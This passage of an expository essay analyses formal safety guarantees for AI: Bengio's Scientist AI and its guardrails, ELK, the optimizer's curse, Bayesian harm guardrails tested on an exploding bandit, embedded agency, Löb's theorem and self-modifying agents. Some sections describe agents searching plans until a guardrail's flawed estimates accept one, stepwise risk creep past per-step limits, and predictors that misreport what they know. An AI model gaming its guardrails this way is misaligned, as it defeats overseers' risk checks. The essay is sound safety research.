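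They say the 1% is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence makes the result so small. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 has a defect that causes all the errors, such as failing to recognise that people can gradually become dependent on a chatbot. The dangerous fraction is then about 10^-4, even if the errors of all the other predictors are independent. If training could increase this fraction 100-fold, the theorem would allow a 1% chance of a dangerous predictor.

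We could not detect the defect by measuring how often each error occurs, because the rate would still be about 1%. We would have to measure how often errors occur together. If errors are independent, one predictor in a million makes any three particular errors, but with the shared defect, about one in 10,000 does.

Errors in a neural network seem likely to share causes, since the same parameters produce all its answers. The guardrail compares the estimated risk of H with and without the chatbot's reply, so one especially simple shared cause is a predictor that gives the same estimate in both cases. The estimated increase is then always zero, and the guardrail approves every reply at any positive threshold. This flaw can produce all 10,000 errors without any coordination between them.

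Such a predictor should have a high training error, because the design requires safety questions to have a significant weight in training, so training should move away from it. But R_shell is the maximum over all bands, including those with a high error, so the theorem's bound could still be weak. An appendix to the paper gives a more detailed bound that treats each band separately and avoids this problem.

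The appendix also shows that the argument depends heavily on the number of independent ways in which predictors can err. In the simplest case, a predictor's errors form a random direction in a space of d dimensions, m of which are relevant to the harm. On average, those m dimensions contain a fraction m/d of the squared error. Suppose a predictor is dangerous if they contain at least twice this fraction of its squared error. With d = 1,000,000 and m = 10,000, the average is 1%, and the probability of reaching 2% is at most about 10^-850. With d = 100 and m = 1, the average is still 1%, but the bound on the probability is 82%. The argument therefore provides almost no protection if a predictor's errors vary in only a hundred independent ways, even if it answers millions of queries.

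Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound weakens if harmful errors line up with the directions in which networks vary most. They also restrict the argument to harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistake. The argument therefore doesn't cover the flood forecaster, because a single forecast of 0.05 instead of 0.4 could lead to the town flooding.

### Predictions that affect the outcome

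Even an oracle without goals can affect the world when people act on its answers. Suppose that a bank will fail with probability 0.05 if the oracle's published forecast is below 0.5. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, customers will rush to withdraw their money, and the bank will fail with probability 0.99. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 are then both accurate. Training the oracle to minimise its squared error on real outcomes would favour the 0.99 forecast, even though publishing it would make the bank almost certain to fail. The expected error would be 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for that forecast, compared with 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the forecast of 0.05.

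*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that designers who want the oracle to choose the prediction that is better for humanity would have to specify what is better, which they had hoped to avoid by building an oracle. The essay's preferred design is an oracle that ignores the effects of its own prediction, so that only one prediction is valid. One way to train such an oracle is to score it only when a random device erases its answer before anyone reads it.

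But the answers may be wrong when people do read them. Suppose the levee will break with probability 0.4 without a forecast, and with probability 0.4 − 0.3q if the oracle publishes a forecast of q, because people will bring sandbags. An oracle that ignores its own influence forecasts 0.4, and the true probability then falls to 0.28.

The Scientist AI's predictor instead answers questions of the form "What would the probability be if the system published q?" The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the predictor, looks for a value of q that equals the answer. In the levee example, that value is 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. Sometimes no such value exists. If people bring sandbags only when the forecast is at least 0.2, and the sandbags reduce the probability from 0.4 to 0.1, every possible forecast is wrong. The closest is 0.2, which is too high by 0.1.

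In the bank example, the scaffold has to choose between two consistent values by a written rule that people can inspect. The rule might be to choose the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This keeps the choice out of the learned network, but the designers then need an objective after all. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that commits least about the future, here 0.05. That rule spares the bank only because of these particular probabilities. If they were 0.01 and 0.95, the scaffold would choose 0.95, the forecast that ruins the bank. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to such counterfactual questions is an open problem.

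### Knowledge that the answers do not express

A network may contain information that does not show up in its answers. Researchers call the problem of training a capable system to report its beliefs honestly "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. For example, a network trained on sensor readings and inspectors' reports could answer "Is the dam cracked?" with either the probability that the dam is cracked or the probability that an inspector would say so. These are similar when inspectors are usually right. But if the sensors reveal a crack that no inspector would notice, the second answer is useless, even though the network has the information people need.

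In a summary of an interview with Bengio, the podcast host Robert Wiblin describes the Scientist AI as an attempt to predict what is probably true instead of what a human would say next. Contextualization helps because users can ask about "the dam is cracked" separately from "an inspector reported a crack". But the network might still treat the first statement as if it meant the second. Developers can't correct this directly, because most claims in the training data aren't labeled as true or false.

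Bengio and colleagues argue that training will favour the intended meaning because it explains more of the data. A single crack can explain sensor readings, inspectors' reports and news stories in several languages, whereas a theory about what people say has to explain each separately. This seems reasonable for topics with plenty of varied evidence, but it is less convincing when people are consistently wrong and measurements are few, since a predictor of human opinion would then explain most of the records well. They present the argument as a premise that needs testing, for instance by checking whether the answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

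They describe the ELK problem as only partly mitigated. Some of what a network has learned may have no equivalent in words, so the Explainer couldn't state it. The safety theorem doesn't require a full solution, because whether a predictor is dangerous depends only on its outputs. A network with a hidden objective therefore counts as dangerous if its answers would cause enough harm. This places such networks in R_shell but doesn't show that they are rare.

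### Criticism and tests

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says he is more convinced than ever that it is possible to build "completely trustworthy" machines. The formal paper claims much less. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, manipulated priors or data, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

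*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an essay on LessWrong, mainly objects that Bengio has not thought through the consequences of success, that the Scientist AI will run into the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that his method will fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions whether an AI that cannot model itself could still predict the world. The 2026 paper partly addresses this last point by including the predictor's published answers in its model of the world. It doesn't address the objection about success, because a very good predictor would be valuable to people who want to build agents, and the paper leaves those agents for later work.

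Bengio and colleagues report no experiments in the formal paper, though Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is building the system in stages and testing each component. One possible test is to train an existing language model further on contextualized data and measure whether it becomes safer and more accurate. Even a good result would be indirect evidence, because the existing model has already learned from ordinary text, while the design requires a predictor that starts with random parameters and sees only contextualized data.

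## From oracle to agent

An oracle makes forecasts but does not act on them. To turn it into an agent, someone has to write a scaffold that queries it about each available action, compares the forecasts and carries out one of the actions. In the reservoir controller, for example, a learned forecaster supplies the probability and a one-line rule chooses the action. We already have a proof about the rule, and we can extend it to the whole controller if we have a bound on the forecaster's error.

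### The composition bound

Let V(a) be the true expected value of action a, and suppose the predictor's estimate of it, V̂(a), is never wrong by more than e. The agent takes the action b with the highest estimate, while the action a* is really the best. Then

V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − e ≥ V̂(a*) − e ≥ V(a*) − 2e.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b has the highest estimate. The chosen action is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one. The factor of 2 appears for the same reason as in the theorem about the learned mail sorter.

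At the reservoir, releasing water costs 10 whatever the forecast is. Only the estimate for holding can be wrong, so the bound shrinks from 2e to e. On the evening when the true probability of a flood is 0.2 and the forecast is 0.05, the forecast is off by 0.15 and the estimated cost of holding is off by 15. The bound allows a loss of 15, but the actual loss is 10, because the controller holds the water at an expected cost of 20 when releasing it would have cost 10. A forecast of 0.1 on an evening with a true probability of 0.25 would produce the full loss of 15.

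The agent makes a mistake only if the errors differ between actions, so a predictor that overrates every action by 50 still leads to the best choice. Moderate errors also do no harm when one action is much better than the others. If the true probability of a flood is 0.6, the forecast has to be too low by at least 0.5 before the controller holds the water.

For a series of T decisions, let V(a) be the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each decision then loses at most 2e, so the series loses at most 2eT.

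The bound reduces a question about the agent's behaviour to a question about one number, the error of the learned component. That error has to be limited for every action the agent compares in every situation it meets, but the statistical guarantees for trained networks limit only the average error.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a predictor rates 999 of 1,000 plans exactly right and overrates the other by 100. Its average error is 0.1, and someone who checks 50 plans at random has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the true values all lie between 0 and 50, an agent that picks the highest-rated plan will always choose the overrated one.

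Ordinary random errors have a similar effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that if we choose the option with the highest estimate, we should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. Their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth exactly 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the winner disappoints by 0.85. The disappointment grows with the number of options:

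| Equally good plans | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

These figures depend on the errors being independent and normally distributed. Similar plans probably get similar errors, so 10,000 variants of one plan may be equivalent to far fewer independent plans. But if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the overestimate grows faster.

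If the plans are equally good, the agent overestimates the plan it picks but loses nothing by picking it. It loses value when the predictor is less accurate about some plans than about others. Suppose there are 100 familiar plans, each worth 50, with errors of standard deviation 1, and 10,000 unfamiliar plans, each worth 40, with errors of standard deviation 5. The highest estimate is about 52.5 among the familiar plans and about 59 among the unfamiliar ones, so the agent almost always picks an unfamiliar plan and loses 10. A wider search makes this worse, because most of the plans it adds are likely to be unfamiliar.

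*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) summarises Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to treat each estimate as evidence and rank the options by their posterior means. If the agent knows that unfamiliar plans are worth 40, give or take 2, it should move only 4/(4 + 25), or about 14%, of the way from 40 to the estimate. The estimate of 59 then becomes about 43, and the agent chooses a familiar plan. The same lecture slides also raise the question of where to get the necessary probability distributions.

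An exact posterior, such as the Scientist AI's training target, already includes this correction. But a real network's estimates deviate from the posterior. To correct for those deviations, the designers would need to know how large they are for each kind of plan, including kinds nobody has tried.

### Situations missing from the data

The predictor learns from records of what other people did, and an agent that acts differently may reach situations that those people avoided. If the reservoir's operators never let the lake rise above 30 metres, accurate forecasts on their records are only weak evidence that the predictor will be accurate at 32 metres. A controller that holds back water for a few evenings too many will raise the lake to that level.

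Small errors can build up in this way. A controller that imitates a skilled operator for 100 hourly decisions might have a 0.1% chance of a mistake in any situation the operator might have reached. If it recovers from every mistake, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1. If its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where it gets everything wrong, the expected number is about 4.9. For small error rates, the expected number grows in proportion to the number of decisions in the first case and roughly with the square of the number of decisions in the second.

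One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert then supplies the correct action for each situation the learner reached. This brings the training data closer to the situations the agent will meet, but the agent must first reach them, at least in a simulation. Simulating the lake at 32 metres requires a model of the levee at that level, and no records exist to check that model against.

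### Treating an action as evidence

An agent can go wrong even when its predictor has unlimited data and predicts the records perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings that omit this knowledge learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

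Now the model has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it then treats "box 1 was opened" as it would treat the expert's choice, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. The true probability is still one half. Writing θ for the location of the prize and a for the action, the mistaken and correct calculations are:

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

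P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

The notation do(a) means that the action a came from outside the recorded process. The action can affect what happens next, but it carries no information about where the prize already was.

A similar mistake could occur at the reservoir. On evenings when the upstream gauge reads high, a flood follows 25% of the time. Suppose the human operators had a rainfall radar that told them which evenings would flood, and they released water only on those evenings. The records then contain no flood damage after a decision to hold. If the scaffold requests the probability of damage given that the gate stayed shut, a perfectly accurate predictor returns 0. The written rule then holds the water every evening, at a true expected cost of 25 instead of 10. The predictor is right about the records, and the rule is right given the number it receives. The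 error is in the scaffold's request, which should have been for the probability of damage if the system itself keeps the gate shut.

Ortega and colleagues also simulate a bandit problem with five options. The best option pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best option 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At the start, a model imitating this expert gives each option a 20% chance of being the best. If the model picks option 3 and treats the pick as the expert's, its probability that option 3 is the best rises to 60% before any reward arrives. Each pick of option 3 multiplies its odds relative to any other option by 6, and each failure to pay divides them by only 3, so the model becomes more confident in option 3 even if it never pays.

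Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the model treated its own actions as evidence, it mostly chose a wrong option in two of the three. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly choosing the best option by the end of all three. Six runs are too few to estimate how often the problem occurs, but the calculation above explains why it does.

A model can learn the correct calculation if an expert who knows the hidden facts watches it act and reveals what they would have done at each point. Recordings alone are not enough, because they do not show what would have followed if the expert had acted differently. Learning from them requires assumptions about what the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues say that how to build these assumptions into training is an open problem. They expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal the hidden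 facts anyway, as when the controller can see the radar too.

For this reason, the Scientist AI's design treats the predictor's published answers as interventions. An agent that uses the predictor would also have to phrase questions about its own actions as interventions.

### A guardrail with cautious theories

Designers can use the oracle's estimates to block dangerous actions that another agent proposes, rather than to choose actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how such a guardrail should work when several theories fit the data and one is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories might dismiss a correct prediction of harm. Relying on the highest risk predicted by any theory would be safe, but it would let far-fetched theories block actions, so the guardrail also has to consider how plausible each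 theory is.

Suppose the reservoir controller proposes to raise the lake, and three theories about the levee remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The levee is sound | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| The levee is worn | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| The levee is hollow | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.071, the posterior probability of failure. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 on this probability would allow the plan. The cautious guardrail instead finds the theory with the largest product, here the hollow levee, and uses that theory's risk of 0.5, so it blocks the plan.

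The first theorem about this rule applies to i.i.d. data, which means independent observations from one fixed distribution. It assumes that the theories make different predictions, that they can be listed one by one, and that the true theory has a prior above zero. The posterior then converges to the true theory. Let τ* be the true theory, τ′ the theory with the largest product, P the posterior and h the risk of harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

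P(τ*) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′) · h(τ′) ≥ P(τ*) · h(τ*),

and dividing by P(τ*) shows that the guardrail's estimate h(τ′) is at least as high as the true risk.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and the estimate can be too low until there is enough. Suppose 0.05 of the first theory's probability belonged instead to a fourth theory, under which the risk is 0.9. Its probability times its risk would be 0.045, so the guardrail would still use the hollow-levee theory's risk of 0.5, even if the fourth theory were true.

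An agent's data are not i.i.d., because its policy changes as it learns. The second theorem covers this case, relying on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues explain this by treating 1 divided by that posterior as the price of a stock. If the true theory generates the data, this price does not rise on average. Such a stock has at most a 1% chance of ever growing a hundredfold, since otherwise buying it and selling at that point would make money on average.

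The guardrail now ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Its estimate is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step from the first observation on, and so never underestimates the risk of any proposed action.

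In the example, an α of 0.05 keeps all three theories. An α of 0.2 removes the hollow-levee theory, so the estimate falls to 0.05 and the guardrail allows the plan. The theorem usually requires a far smaller α. If the true theory has a prior of 1/1,000 and δ is 1%, α has to be below 0.00001, so a theory with a posterior of about one in 100,000 can block an action. The designers also have to guess the true theory's prior, because they don't know which theory is true.

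Both results require realizability. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can happen without it. A coin is fair, but the only two theories considered are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near-certainty of one theory and near-certainty of the other. If one theory implied that an action was harmful and the other that it was safe, the estimated risk would swing too.

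A theory can also predict harm from a harmless action. If the guardrail blocks this action every time, the agent may never get the evidence that would refute the theory. The dogmatic prior traps AIXI in the same way. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a human mentor could limit this excessive caution by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

The data may also fail to distinguish between "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm". The two theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. A guardrail with a small enough α would probably keep both. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt at tampering, before any data distinguish the two theories.

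### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem with ten options. Ten yes-or-no features describe each option, and a hidden list determines which features are worth a point. The agent sees the features and, after each choice, receives a reward equal to the chosen option's points plus random noise. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible lists, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

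The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to the average value of the best option. The most rewarding options are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. They compared the two cautious guardrails with one that uses the posterior probability of harm and one that uses the true theory, which a real guardrail would not know.

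Even the cheating guardrail often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed a 10% risk at each step. With a stricter limit, both it and the posterior guardrail almost eliminated explosions. The second cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed about as well as the posterior guardrail, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both.

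This result is disappointing for the cautious rule because the theorem applies only when α is very small. The true theory's prior is 1/1,024, so a guarantee with 95% probability requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee for an α above 1/1,024.

In practice, estimates with larger values of α were at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guaranteed. But they were usually too low for actions with a true risk of 50%. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less, so an engineer who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

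### Where the oracle comes from

The obvious objection is that the theorems assume a Bayesian oracle, and obtaining one is the hard part. Anyone who had one could think of several cautious rules for using it. Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's authors, expected many alignment researchers to raise this objection and add that accurate estimates of harm might require solving the ELK problem. He agreed with them and thought Bengio probably would too. He found the paper interesting mainly for what it shows about Bengio's plans, which aim for a safety case that includes proofs rather than a formal proof of safety.

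In the exploding bandit, the oracle was an exact calculation over 1,024 theories. A real guardrail would need a trained network to approximate the posterior and a second approximation to search for cautious theories. Bengio and colleagues list both as open problems and ask how to ensure the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates.

The optimizer's curse could easily cause this. Suppose an agent tries 10,000 versions of a plan, each with a true risk of 10%, and the guardrail's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 in the log-odds. About 80 versions would have an estimated risk below 1%. An agent that revises its plan until the guardrail accepts it will find one of them, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The cautious rule protects against uncertainty about which theory is true, but not against errors in calculating the posterior.

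The definition of harm can also have loopholes. In their 2026 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their own definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. But an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will accept puts the definition under optimization pressure.

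### Safe steps and unsafe trajectories

A guardrail that checks one action at a time can allow a high total risk. If each of the bandit's 25 steps has a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. At the reservoir, if the limit were 0.1% per evening, a controller that used all of it every evening for ten years would have a 97% chance of causing a disaster. To keep the total below 1%, the limit would have to be about three in a million per evening.

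This calculation assumes that each evening's risk is separate, but sometimes the danger comes from many actions together. Suppose the controller raises the lake by five centimetres every evening, and the guardrail compares the risk of each step with the risk of leaving the lake as it is. Each step adds 0.09 to the log-odds of a levee failure, and the guardrail's limit is 0.1. It approves every step because each comparison starts from the level the previous step produced. After 50 evenings, the log-odds have risen by 4.5, which multiplies the odds by 90 and raises an initial risk of 0.1% to about 8%.

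Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper therefore uses separate limits for each answer and for the whole trajectory. Even a guardrail based on the exact posterior could keep every answer within its limit and still exceed the limit for the trajectory, so the paper treats the trajectory's safety as a further condition that designers have to check or assume. One option is to give the system a total risk budget and subtract from it with every approval. With a total budget of 0.69 in the log-odds, the guardrail would stop approving increases in the lake level after seven evenings.

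Once the system has used up its budget, it then needs something safe to do. The 2026 paper assumes that declining to answer is the cautious option for an oracle. But if the guardrail blocks every movement of the gate on an evening with a 20% chance of a flood, the gate stays shut and the town bears that risk. The paper says that an agent needs a conservative default action for such cases, which someone has to design separately.

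Alternatively, the guardrail could estimate the probability of harm at any later time if the agent takes this step. That estimate would cover the whole trajectory, but it depends on what the agent will do on later evenings. Those actions depend in turn on what the guardrail will allow, so the predictor would have to predict a system that includes itself.

### Tool or agent?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that an advanced AI would be an agent. He suggested building a "tool AI" that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to a person. The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools, because a system that waits for people to approve every step is slower and less profitable, and one that can choose its own experiments and calculations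 learns more.

Gwern's argument gives a reason to expect people to build agents, but it doesn't show that a tool would be unsafe while it remains a tool. It is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by building only oracles, because the owner of a good flood forecaster can save the cost of a night shift by connecting it to the gate.

Under Russell's definition, the combined system is an agent because it perceives and acts. LawZero does not dispute this, and in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper it proposes putting whatever agency a system needs into explicit scaffold code that people can audit. Every choice made outside the predictor has to follow written criteria, and the predictor acts as a guardrail. The paper does not prove that agents built this way are safe.

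Keeping the predictor and the decision rule separate still has practical advantages. If the town decides that a flood would cost 200 instead of 100, someone can change one number in the rule, and the controller will release the water whenever the forecast exceeds 0.05. If a single network had been trained to operate the gate, the developers would have to retrain it and test whether the change had worked. After a bad decision, engineers can look up the forecast and see whether the error came from the forecast or the rule. They can also have the agent compare fewer plans. With independent normal errors, comparing 30 equally good plans instead of 10,000 reduces the average overestimate for the winning plan from 3.85 standard deviations to 2.04, although the agent may miss a better plan.

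These advantages depend on how the scaffold queries the network. The composition bound applies if the scaffold has the network predict the outcome of each action, then compares those outcomes using a written objective. The scaffold could instead have the network predict what a skilled operator would do, then take that action. The code would be even shorter and easier to audit, but the network would be making the decision, and the objective would be whatever the predicted operator wants.

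The Scientist AI would not prevent this. Bengio and colleagues point out that a good predictor could still predict the next word of a text, because a scaffold can ask it whether statements describing each possible continuation are true. They present this as evidence that the design need not give up the abilities of ordinary language models. It also means that a few lines of code could turn the predictor back into a system that imitates people. If another program executed the resulting text as commands, the result would be an agent with no written objective to inspect.

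## Proofs about an agent that reasons about itself

To estimate the risk of a whole series of actions, a guardrail must predict what it will allow later, so its world model must include itself. Most of the theorems so far exclude this case. AIXI, for example, is outside its environment, and nothing that happens in the environment can alter it.

Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game. The player sees only the screen, affects the game only through the controller, and could in principle hold the entire game in his head. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, which undermines the usual theorems in at least three ways.

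One problem is that the reservoir controller's memory is too small to hold a detailed description of a world that contains both that memory and a river. The controller might instead store a few short laws that generate the whole world, but it couldn't work out most of their consequences, and a Bayesian is supposed to know all the consequences of its beliefs.

A second problem is that the world may react to the agent's model. If builders will look at any map of an unfinished road and then build the road somewhere else, no map of its route can be accurate. In such a case, the realizability premise is contradictory, not just doubtful.

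The third problem concerns the agent's own choice. To maximise expected utility, an agent needs a value for every action, including the ones it won't take. If the controller works out from its own code that it will hold the water tonight, the probability that it releases the water is 0. The probability of a flood given a release is then 0/0, which is undefined.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent that reasons by proof can get into worse trouble than an undefined value. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent knows its own code and the code of its tiny universe, which simply sets U equal to A. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form

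(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y),

where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If the search ends without one, it takes the $10. This looks safe, because $5 is never worth more than $10. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. We write □P for "P is provable". Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P:

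□(□P → P) → □P.

Now let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it takes the $5.
2. Since A is 5, the universe sets U to 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A is not 10, the second half is true as well. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can carry out these steps itself by reading the code, which means that □P → P is provable.
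5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

A real search has a time limit, so step 5 needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which exists.

What the agent proved is true. Because it takes the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true simply because its condition is false, as with "if 2 + 2 = 5, it gets $0". Checking the proof line by line would reveal no error, and a test of the prediction would show the agent taking $5 and receiving $5. The mistake was to use this kind of "if" to judge what would have happened had the agent taken the $10.

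Löb's theorem has a short proof, which matters for some of the remedies below. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Logicians have known how to construct such self-referring sentences since Kurt Gödel's work in 1931.

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. A system that can check proofs can also prove that S is provable (□S → □□S).
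3. Putting these together, P is provable.
4. We are given that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, then P.
5. But that is exactly what S states, so we have just proved S. By step 4, P follows.

### Attempts to repair the agent

The agent above takes $10 only by default, but changing that doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better action. In this universe it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the spurious proofs are also short, and they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. If we replace the universe's code with a more convoluted program that does the same thing, the agent may find a spurious proof first.

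Making the agent slightly unsure of its own action gives it defined probabilities, but not necessarily sensible ones. Suppose the reservoir controller believes it would release the water only if a power surge tripped the relay, and surges also damage the pumps, at a cost of 50. The expected cost given a release is then 60 instead of 10. On an evening with a flood probability of 0.4, the expected cost of holding the water is 40, so the controller holds it. It keeps doing so on such evenings, and therefore only ever observes releases caused by surges.

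Forcing the agent to occasionally take each action at random would correct that belief, provided the agent can't predict when it is about to do so. Even then, a random action can have different consequences from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, so the agent might learn that stealing is worthwhile, even though it would never be hired if it stole as a matter of policy.

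They do not expect intelligent machines to choose wrongly between two banknotes, but the example matters to them because nobody has a satisfactory account of what would happen if a known program did something other than what it does. The scaffold at the reservoir avoids this question because its designers wrote the comparison from outside. It gives the predictor "hold" and "release" as two inputs, without reasoning about which one its own code will select.

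This stops working when something else depends on the same code. Suppose a second reservoir's controller runs the same program on the same readings, and the valley below can take water from either reservoir but not both. If each controller assumes the other will hold its water, both will release and flood the valley.

Löb's theorem can help in such cases. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is provable, and the programs cooperate. This argument has the same form as the one that led to the $5, but here the result is good for both players. The argument works even if the programs' code is quite different.

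### The Gödel machine

An agent that can reason about its own code might also rewrite it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary, possibly poor policy for dealing with the environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms describing the hardware, the initial program, the environment, the rewards and the utility function u.

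The searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a candidate replacement program and an attempted proof. It is looking for a proof of a "target theorem":

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present program).

When it finds one and there is enough time left, the machine switches. The new program can replace everything, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber proves in one paragraph that every such change is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. Keeping the present program includes continuing the search, so the utility of keeping it already accounts for every better replacement the machine might find later. If a much better one were likely to turn up soon, the target theorem would be false.

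The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also need to be true. An axiom stating that the river never floods in July could be consistent with the rest of the system, and it would let the machine prove that deleting the forecaster every July saves computing time without doing any harm. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a related objection to all agents based on logical proof. Proofs about a goal in the outside world depend on assumed prior probabilities, and even finding a correlation in past experience assumes that the agent's memory is reliable.

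The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove. Some rewrites should be easy to prove useful, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine without changing its output. Proving that a better-trained network should replace a flood forecaster is much harder, because the machine would need a theorem about how the new network performs on the real river. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. That seems wrong for learned components, since developers routinely replace one network with another that did better in tests, without proving anything about either.

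Finding the proofs may also take too long. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs according to their length, and its speed is the best possible up to a constant factor. For a program of 100 bits, that constant is about 2^100, or 10^30. A Gödel machine, which nobody has built in full, could in principle speed up its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the faster searcher is better.

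### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that builds a successor to make decisions of its own must trust the successor's judgement, which isn't necessary when it only doubles the speed of a subroutine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, which then approve others, like tiles repeating across a floor.

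Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action achieves a goal G, such as keeping the town dry. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system T but thinks faster. The agent can't list everything the successor will do, since otherwise it would hardly need one. It knows only that the successor will take an action b if T proves that b achieves G. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove, for every action b,

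□(b achieves G) → (b achieves G).

The statement "if T proves that action b achieves G, then b achieves G" is the premise of Löb's theorem. An agent that could prove this statement for every b could also prove that every b achieves G, including opening all the gates at once, and its proofs would no longer separate good actions from bad ones. So if T is useful, the agent cannot prove that a successor using T is trustworthy, even though both reason in exactly the same way. For the same reason, it can't prove that its own future decisions will be sound.

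The simplest way around this is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus an axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same kind of axiom about T₁, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent an agent using T₁ from trusting proofs in T₀, because the two systems are different. An agent using T₁₀ can build a successor that uses T₉, but after ten generations the successor uses T₀ and can't approve a successor of its own. Designers could start with a million levels, but a program that revised itself ten times a second would use them up in about 28 hours.

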